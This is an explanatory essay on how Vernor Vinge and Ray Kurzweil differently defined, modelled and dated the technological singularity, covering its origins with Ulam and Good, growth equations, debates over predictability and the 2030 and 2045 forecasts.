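# Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil on the technological singularity: one word, two views

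## Where the word came from and how Kurzweil credited Vinge

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human, after which change may become too fast or too strange for ordinary people to follow. Two Americans did most to spread the idea. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the phrase its modern sense in the early 1980s. Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), an inventor and author, took it up later and brought it to a far larger public with a 2005 book. They did not mean quite the same thing by the word, and part of the difference shows in how each man told its history.

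Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and for most of his career he wrote fiction only in the summers and over Christmas. His novella *True Names* (1981) described a shared computer world of aliases and virtual agents three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, as Kelly (2010) noted in the profile *Singular Visionary*. According to the trade magazine Locus, he won Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction, for his novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End*.

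Kurzweil came to the subject from engineering. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with dozens of patents, for inventions including electronic synthesizers, early text-recognition software and devices for the blind. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls that he concluded in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so he started to model technology trends in order to design for the components that would exist when a product reached the market.

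### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" in anything like this sense is in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay by Ulam (1958) for his friend and fellow mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

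Ulam reports the remark in a single sentence, without a date or quotation marks, so readers cannot separate von Neumann's words from Ulam's own. Later writers have dated the conversation to the 1940s or 1950s and attributed the phrase to von Neumann, which is likely but goes beyond the text. The sentence before the remark describes von Neumann's fear that humanity might lose its curiosity about science, and Ulam does not mention thinking machines there. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

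The second ancestor is I. J. Good, a British statistician who published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

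Vinge does not seem to have got the idea from Ulam's sentence. In a January 2001 interview with *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he explained that he had looked for precursors when he wrote his NASA essay, and he named von Neumann's remark as one. The familiar account that traces the idea from von Neumann to Vinge is therefore largely Vinge's own reconstruction, made about ten years after he started using the word.

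### Vinge's singularity, 1982 to 1993

Vinge had written about the idea even earlier. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* printed in 1966, is about intelligence amplification, the raising of a natural mind by technical means, and its ending touches on how radically things might then change. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge*, he said the word was first used on a panel at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Wired (2012) that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had been at the conference and that the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan had sat on the panel.

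In a 2008 conversation, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that he first met the roboticist Hans Moravec there, and that Moravec immediately objected to the name but agreed with everything else. Moravec argued that a participant in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and he intended "to ride that curve". Kurzweil later took much the same position. These details rest on Vinge's memory, and in 2012 he still qualified the claim of first use with "I think".

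The printed record starts with a column of about 900 words that Vinge published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the dictionary gives no earlier example. The column predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a change that people cannot see past, which Vinge compares to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge's evidence came partly from fellow science-fiction writers, who were already troubled by the prospect because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

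Vinge worked the problem into a novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters skip over a stretch of future history and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. The philosopher Max More later credited the book with popularizing the term.

The fullest statement is the paper Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It compares the approaching change to the rise of human life on Earth and names one precise cause, the creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge lists four ways this could happen:

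- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. He also kept the routes that enhance humans. Reason's interview with him more than a decade later includes the idea that humans may "create or become" creatures who surpass them.

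Minds greater than ours would make progress faster, and that progress would include creating still greater minds on a shorter time scale. Vinge compares this to the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials even faster would have a similar advantage over humans. He calls the event a singularity because existing models fail at that point and "a new reality rules".

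The paper then discusses Ulam's sentence, but Vinge credits it with only part of his idea. He reads von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge writes, and without it he would expect only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In 2008 he went further, telling Orban that the incomprehensibly fast progress von Neumann imagined probably will not happen unless something smarter than humans appears.

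### How the word reached Kurzweil

Other people had already begun to define the word by speed alone. The dictionary quotes a 1989 story in *Analog*, Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", in which a character attributes the Singularity to Vinge and explains it as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. That definition leaves out superhuman intelligence. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was joking about the Singularity as an illness whose sufferers believed the microelectronics industry was doomed. Four years later, the economist Robin Hanson ran an online debate on the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the people he invited, who included Good, Minsky, Moravec and More but not Kurzweil.

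In a 2014 article for *Vanity Fair*, *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist Kurt Andersen counted only one reference to the "Technological Singularity" in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in a footnote. Kurzweil's later account is broadly consistent with that. In 2005, he described the 1999 book as a study of the growing intimacy between biological and artificial intelligence. He also said he could not tell when he first became aware of the Singularity, and he called the process "a progressive awakening".

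Kurzweil's website republished Vinge's paper in 2001 under the title *What is the Singularity?*. In February 2002 it published *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange in which Kurzweil uses the word as his own and connects it to a theory he had developed during the 1990s.

He calls this theory the law of accelerating returns. It holds that technology, like biological evolution before it, progresses exponentially, because each stage supplies more powerful tools for building the next. In the exchange with More he derives the simplest case. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

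V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W and V both grow in proportion to e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

Kurzweil says his data show growth that is faster than exponential. Early in the twentieth century, computing power per unit cost took three years to double. By mid-century it took two years, and by about 2000 it took one. He argues that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. It is extremely steep but finite at every date.

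Kurzweil estimates that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. The best-known consequence is his conclusion that the twenty-first century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, while a smoothly rising rate gives closer to 15,000. The arithmetic is sound either way, but the conclusion depends on whether "progress" has a rate that anyone can measure. The equations also do not show when a machine would overtake a human being.

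### The credit in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil acknowledges Vinge in the first chapter of the 2005 book, in a section that shares the book's title. After a one-line joke from the computer scientist Mark Miller, the section opens with a long passage from Vinge's 1993 paper, starting at the question "What are the consequences of this event?" In the paper, Vinge has just defined the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil leaves out that definition and the four routes to it, so a reader who sees the passage under the heading "The Singularity Is Near" will naturally take the event to be the Singularity itself.

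Kurzweil then quotes Good's argument, also in shortened form. He stops at the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humanity need ever make, and omits Good's condition that the machine be docile. Vinge had quoted that condition and objected that a machine that intelligent would not be anyone's tool.

Kurzweil's short history of the word begins with mathematics. He illustrates a singularity with the function y = 1/x, which grows past every finite limit as x approaches zero, and then turns to black holes in astrophysics. He credits von Neumann with the first reference to a singularity in human history and Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. He credits Vinge with writing about a "technological singularity" in *Omni* in 1983 and in *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986. He also credits Vinge's 1993 paper and correctly reports its central claim about superhuman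 entities.

Kurzweil gives credit generously and, for the most part, accurately. But he leaves out Vinge's reservation that von Neumann used the right word for a different thing, although he knew the paper in which Vinge made it. Earlier in the chapter, Kurzweil draws two observations from Ulam's sentence, acceleration and singularity, and explains the first as the claim that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only of "ever accelerating" progress. Kurzweil's reading makes von Neumann a forerunner of the law of accelerating returns.

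Kurzweil also places his own books in the sequence. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989) predicted machines that would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He sets it beside Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which reached a similar conclusion from the progress of robotics, and places his 1999 book after Vinge's paper. This order presents Kurzweil as having reached the idea independently. His earlier work supports that account, and he took mainly the name from Vinge.

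Kurzweil then defines the Singularity in his own terms, as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says it will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves, though growth rates will remain finite. He finds it difficult but not impossible to see past the event horizon.

The passage Kurzweil borrowed from Vinge ends with "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Kurzweil's account of the Singularity continues with a list of more than thirty principles, which doesn't mention this loss of control. The list opens with the doubling rate of technical innovation. Machines that redesign themselves appear much later, in a feedback loop too fast for unaided people to follow. Kurzweil uses this loop to answer critics who had argued that acceleration must stop once it outruns human minds. He replies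 that nonbiological minds will keep the trend going. By the end of the list, he predicts that intelligence will fill the universe and that "we will determine our own fate".

Kurzweil does say, a few pages earlier, that the Singularity will amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. In the imaginary dialogue that closes the chapter, Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, worries about a "precarious runaway phenomenon", and Charles Darwin replies that this is basically what evolution is.

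## What drives the singularity and whether anyone can see past it

Vinge and Kurzweil both expect machines to take over the work of improving machines, but they disagree about how this will affect existing trends. Vinge expects it to break those trends because human minds will no longer be doing the inventing, while Kurzweil expects it to keep them going after human minds have become too slow to sustain them.

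### A new kind of mind

Vinge stated the idea most compactly in September 1998, in his replies to commenters in Robin Hanson's online debate. He argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither claim depends on a growth curve. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether near-vertical growth was part of the definition, Vinge called it a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His reason, which also appears in his NASA paper, was that each faster way of running "what if" trials has sped up adaptation, and machines could run them faster than brains.

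Without such minds, Vinge expected the existing curves to flatten. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he described a future in which nobody can automate the design of ever more complex hardware. People would have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but progress would end. In 1998 he suggested a possible cause, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the steady exponential improvement of computer hardware. Under the counterpoint, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power therefore adds the same fixed amount, and software improves only linearly over time. Vinge did not claim this was true, but he took the possibility seriously. When he listed his bets for the email list, he ranked a failure to manage complexity second, behind a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence.

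In the 1993 paper, Vinge returned to the science-fiction writers whose trouble he had described in *Omni*. They now "felt an opaque wall across the future", and even an interplanetary civilization, let alone a galactic empire, seemed to belong to beings beyond humans. The characters are a greater difficulty than the machinery, because a writer can describe a starship without knowing how to build one but will find it much harder to write the thoughts of someone far more intelligent.

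How much people can foresee beyond the singularity depends on how the new minds differ from ours. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one except that it runs faster. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. Such a mind would be formidable, but it would still have the kinds of thoughts people have.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that is better than a human's, not just faster. He asked whether a dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life run at very high speed. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, in which the mind is only faster, and he thought the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about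 the strong form.

Vinge could say little about strong superhumanity, but he expected such minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Human stories and much of human ethics assume that selves are separate and stay roughly the same size.

### One continuous curve

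Vinge and Kurzweil discussed the Singularity in a moderated chat on the website SCIFI.COM in June 2002. In the transcript, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil says that a machine which matches and then passes human intelligence is not the Singularity but "merely" the means by which technology will continue to grow exponentially. Vinge had earlier written that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity.

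In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides the past and future into six epochs: physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. In his account, genes produced brains, brains produced technology, and the handover from brains to machines is one more step in the same process.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. To show that he had not picked convenient events, he combined fifteen lists from other people and reference works and got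 the same pattern.

The chart is weaker evidence than it looks. In both of those examples, the gap between one event and the next is about half the time from the earlier event to the present. A line with that pattern would put infinitely many milestones just before the present, whatever year someone drew it. People also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and combining many lists does not remove a bias that all the lists share.

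Kurzweil describes the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, but says the mathematics contains no discontinuity. An exponential curve grows by the same proportion in every equal interval, so where it looks nearly vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Because the curve alone can't locate the Singularity, Kurzweil relies on how the change appears to unenhanced observers, who see a rupture.

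His examples of accelerated progress are also less informative about better minds than they seem. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, and calculates that they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the whole figure, and the calculation covers only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

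Kurzweil did expect more than speed. One of his principles is that machines can merge and then separate again, which closely resembles Vinge's account of strong superhumanity. Vinge thought this would undermine the idea of a self. Kurzweil writes that humans call this "falling in love" but can do it only briefly and unreliably.

### Does the curve reach infinity?

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had objected to Vinge's choice of name in 1982, tried to express the difference in equations. He discussed them with Kurzweil and Vinge in published emails from 1997 to 2003. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gives a short version of his argument.

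Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers. Moravec assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed:

V = exp(W)

One discovery might halve the number of steps in a calculation, and another might double the number of circuits that fit on a chip. Together, they make the computer four times as fast. If people add knowledge (W) at a constant rate, then W = t and the computer's speed (V) is exp(t), which is ordinary exponential growth.

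Now suppose that computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate equal to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Rearranging gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides, and choosing the starting point of the clock to remove the constant, gives −exp(−W) = t, and therefore:

V = −1/t

Here time t is negative and rises toward zero. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and at t = 0 the formula has no value. This is a finite-time singularity, which means growth that would become infinite at a definite date.

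Kurzweil's equations in his exchange with Max More produced only ordinary exponential growth. In his simplest case, a new piece of knowledge adds a fixed amount to a computer's power, while in Moravec's model it multiplies the power the computer already has.

Moravec admitted that his assumption was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing store of it may take more and more computation. But he found that a much weaker assumption still produces a singularity. If V = W², perhaps because the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W still becomes infinite in a finite time. If V = W, it grows only exponentially. Any power of W above 1 is enough, but the singularity comes later as the power gets closer to 1. Starting from W = 1 with computers doing all the work, W becomes infinite at t =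 1 with a power of 2 and at t = 10 with a power of 1.1.

In the emails, Kurzweil preferred an equation that falls between these cases:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

With x = 1 at t = 0, its solution is x = exp(exp(t) − 1). This is the double exponential growth that he sees in computing, and it never reaches infinity. The table compares it with an ordinary exponential and with dx/dt = x², the equation for Moravec's computer speed, all from the same starting point.

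| Time t | Exponential, dx/dt = x | Double exponential, dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | Finite-time singularity, dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no finite value |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | no solution |

The last two columns diverge only near the end. At t = 0.1 the values are 1.1109 and 1.1111, a difference far too small to detect in historical computer prices. Kurzweil agreed in the emails that past data could not distinguish the two cases.

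The problem is worse in Moravec's most realistic version, where people keep adding knowledge at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Computer speed then follows an ordinary exponential almost exactly for most of its history. Computers contribute as much as people only at t = −0.69, which is one doubling time of the earlier exponential before the curve becomes infinite. On this model, decades of steady growth would give almost no warning of the singularity.

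On the email list, Hanson objected to Vinge's claim, as he read it, that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He pointed out that progress accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. The first point shows that processor speed cannot be the only cause. Moravec's mixed equation can answer the second, since it predicts that computers will make little difference until their contribution rivals that of people. But that answer also means that the historical record cannot confirm the equation.

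The equations are Moravec's reading of Vinge, who wrote only one short reply in the emails. In 1998 Vinge had already told one of Hanson's commentators that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He had taken the metaphor from general relativity, where a singularity marks where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. So Kurzweil's insistence on finite growth does not contradict Vinge.

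The more important dispute in the emails is about whether existing trends will continue once machines take over the work. Moravec argued that trends set by the pace of human work become obsolete at that point. Kurzweil replied that the Singularity is what allows the trends to continue. Moravec has the stronger argument on whether anyone can extrapolate past that point. Kurzweil's trend in computing has survived several changes of technology, but people designed the machines in every case. His equation has no term for who does the thinking, so it gives no reason to expect the same rates when the designers are a million times faster.

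### Looking past the event horizon

Kurzweil compares the limit of what people today can foresee to the event horizon of a black hole, which no light escapes, so nobody outside can see in. He accepts that some would call the Singularity incomprehensible, and says that this is one reason for the name. But he thinks humans can reason abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

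Kurzweil's most important statement of this kind is that the new intelligence will still represent human civilization. He says future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will derive from human designs. This prediction does not follow from the growth curve, which concerns how much computing power there will be. It also depends on a broad meaning of "human", and Kurzweil says our understanding of the term will change.

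In the 2002 chat, Kurzweil had conceded more to Vinge. Dozois asked what the Singularity would look like from the inside, and Vinge answered that it depended on the observer. He cited Moravec's old point that someone riding the curve sees no singularity. For someone with only a human intellect, Vinge said, the transition "could be pretty unknowable", and people could approach it only by analogy. Kurzweil replied, "We're thinking alike here", and added that by definition we cannot describe processes more intelligent than ourselves.

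Their remaining disagreement was about who the observer would be. Kurzweil said that the machines we build will be closer to us, in evolutionary terms, than we are to ants. Vinge answered, "The early machines anyway." Kurzweil called this a good point but maintained that people would merge with the machines and then evolve into them. If he is right, the people who matter most will grow more intelligent along with the machines and will follow events as they happen. Vinge allowed for that possibility, but his claim that events past the singularity are opaque applies to people who stay human. It also applies to anyone trying to predict those events today, since becoming more intelligent later doesn't help them make a forecast now.

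In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people were mixing up separate theories under the word "Singularity". He distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School and leading advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates future change | Change follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise dates |
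| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good) | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away quickly and produces superintelligence |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky noted that the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, must assume that the AI's effects are predictable and that it won't make progress much faster than the trend. Kurzweil makes such forecasts. Vinge fits his label less neatly, because the mechanism in his 1993 paper is largely Good's feedback loop, and by 1998 he no longer defended absolute unpredictability without reservation.

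Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of the Event Horizon claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To predict its individual moves, you would have to play at its level, but even a weak player could predict that it would win. An observer who can't follow a superior mind's reasoning may still know something about the result.

Hanson had made a more general objection in the 1998 debate. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can reason abstractly, and have language and sciences of the mind, so they should be able to understand higher minds at least in outline, if slowly. Bostrom added that if knowledge of the post-singularity world were truly impossible, nobody would have reason to try to make the singularity go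 well. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that would bind any intelligence, such as the speed of light.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favored the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had seemed more and more plausible to him. In that view, most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, while drawing on an extraordinarily powerful intuition that coordinated vast amounts of information. People could imagine such a creature fairly well. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many readers. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition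 was slow enough.

This mostly satisfied Hanson that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but it also left Vinge with a weaker claim. On 16 September Vinge told the list that his two claims left the form of the post-human world entirely open. Hanson gave up the same day, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Vinge offered scenarios of what might lie past the singularity and warned the other participants that they were not consistent with one another. With his replies he included one from 1996, in which a worldwide network of minds shares knowledge much as bacteria exchange genes, and selves merge or split as the work requires. He introduced it, with a "[sic]" and a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

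## When it was supposed to happen

Vinge's date of 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045, which people often compare, refer to different events. Vinge was dating the first greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human level by 2029 and a much larger change to follow in 2045. Because 2030 was the end of Vinge's range, he generally expected the machines sooner than Kurzweil did.

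### Vinge's range

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted in March 1993 that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. One of them, Good, thought in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

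Vinge gave specific years for his forecast because anyone can keep saying "thirty years from now" without ever being wrong. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named no most likely year, but the middle of that range is around 2017, more than a decade before Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. To get a date from that trend, he also needed to know how much hardware a mind requires, and experts disagreed widely about this. He described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, so between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Another minority suspected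 that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Because computing power grows exponentially, large disagreements about the brain's computing power lead to smaller disagreements about dates. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, hardware closes the first gap in 2007 and the second in 2042. Estimates of the brain's power that differ by a factor of ten million therefore put matching hardware only 35 years apart.

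Matching the brain's hardware was only the first condition. Vinge expected developing the software to involve many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He did not estimate how long after. In comments he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that the range still seemed reasonable to him (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*).

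### How it might never come

Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. In 1993 he thought it might never come if the higher estimates of the brain's power were right, or if the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines were right. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work. Digital signal processing might become superb, but nothing would ever "wake up".

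By 2003 Vinge believed he had missed the strongest argument, which was that engineers might build hardware with enough raw power and still fail to organize it into a superhuman mind. This failure was behind a rule he had suggested in 1998, that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. In a September 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) described it as the possibility that "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law".

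The rule is S = k log₁₀ H, where H is the power of the hardware, S is the effectiveness of the best software that runs on it, and k is a constant. If k is 1 and H starts at one million, S starts at 6. A thousandfold improvement in hardware raises S to 9, a second raises it to 12, and a third raises it to 15. Each step adds 3 points, so the first improves the software by half and the third by only a quarter. If hardware power doubles every year, each step takes about ten years, so after three decades the best software is two and a half times as effective on hardware that is a billion times as powerful.

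Vinge listed signs that the rule was at work: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too weak to support radical hardware research. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* is set in such a future, where people still depend on programs thousands of years old.

The other alternative in the 2005 talk is a catastrophe before the singularity. Vinge concluded that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. His forecast of 2030 therefore applied only if neither software engineering nor civilization failed before then.

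### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's calculation in the 2005 book starts from the computing power of the brain. One of his estimates uses a University of Texas simulation that reproduced the function of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum with about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per second for each neuron. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Other methods gave similar or lower figures, but Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought copying a particular person's memories and personality might take 10¹⁹.

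Kurzweil next considers cost, using price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys. His main projection was that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020 because he expected specialized chips and the idle capacity of computers on the Internet to provide shortcuts.

Kurzweil expected the software to take about ten years longer and much of it to come from studying the brain. In a Q&A about the book, he said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen brain regions. He predicted that they would have effective models of every region by the mid-2020s, that engineers would use the brain's methods to build machines, and that a machine would match human intelligence by the end of that decade. His criterion was the Turing test, in which judges exchange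 text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In 1999, he had predicted that a machine would pass it by 2029.

Kurzweil gets the date of 2045 from a separate calculation. He assumes ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, or 10²⁶ for all human brains together, and compares this with the computing capacity the world adds in a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
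|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity added per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | About equal | A billion times greater |

Kurzweil sets the date of the Singularity at 2045, when he expects intelligence to have expanded a billionfold. He writes that it will not come in the early 2030s, because machine capacity will then only equal humanity's, which he does not yet consider a profound expansion of intelligence.

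The first of the calculation's two weak points is the choice of threshold. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts accepted that a billionfold expansion might give an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. A thousandfold expansion would be just as defensible and would give an earlier date.

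The second is the rate of growth. Between the two columns, the computing that $1,000 buys rises by a factor of a billion, or thirty doublings. At the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2005, this would take until the early 2060s. For it to happen by 2045, the doubling time has to shrink to an average of about five months, so the date depends on his claim that growth is double exponential.

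In the 2002 *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 without tearing "the fabric of human understanding" until the 2040s. Kurzweil answered that a machine able to pass the Turing test would not change history immediately. He said it would "take a bit longer" for people to build many more such machines, for those machines to develop into true superintelligences, and for nanotechnology to mature alongside them.

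That explains why there might be a delay, but not why it should last about fifteen years. Earlier in the same chat, Kurzweil had argued that a machine at human level would necessarily soar past it, partly because machines can share what they know. Vinge thought the second and third generations of such machines might follow within weeks. If he was right, the two dates would nearly coincide.

### Trend lines and scenarios

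Vinge and Kurzweil spoke on the same day at the Singularity Summit in San Jose in October 2008. Vinge opened the meeting in conversation with the television reporter Bob Pisani. According to Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, Vinge stuck to his old forecast that the singularity would happen by 2030, "barring major human disasters". He also told Pisani that "Classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed", because technology was improving too quickly for anyone to predict the future with certainty. He advised planners to work through a range of scenarios and to read more science fiction.

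Kurzweil updated the graphs in his book, most of which had stopped around 2002. Wood reports that the new versions continued to 2007 and still appeared to show acceleration. The science journalist John Horgan had listed fields where progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion and gene therapy. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially, but argued that medicine would start to do so as it became an information science.

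Kurzweil's general defense of the method compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very well. In the same way, he argued, nobody can say which company or project will succeed, but the overall capability of information technology follows a smooth curve. This is a good argument about the price of computing, to which thousands of separate projects contribute, but a weaker one about the date of human-level AI, which could depend on a few discoveries. Machines that do research could also change the rate of progress, while gas molecules do not change the laws they follow.

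Vinge was not entirely consistent either, since his date of 2030 came from a hardware trend line. Scenarios cannot supply a date, but he used them to decide what to look for. In his 2003 comments, he picked out two trends as especially important: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying biological methods to massively parallel systems.

### The record at the end of 2026

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his dates. Other forecasts had moved closer to his. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the consensus was between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was writing his early drafts. By May 2022 it had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, which he joked put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

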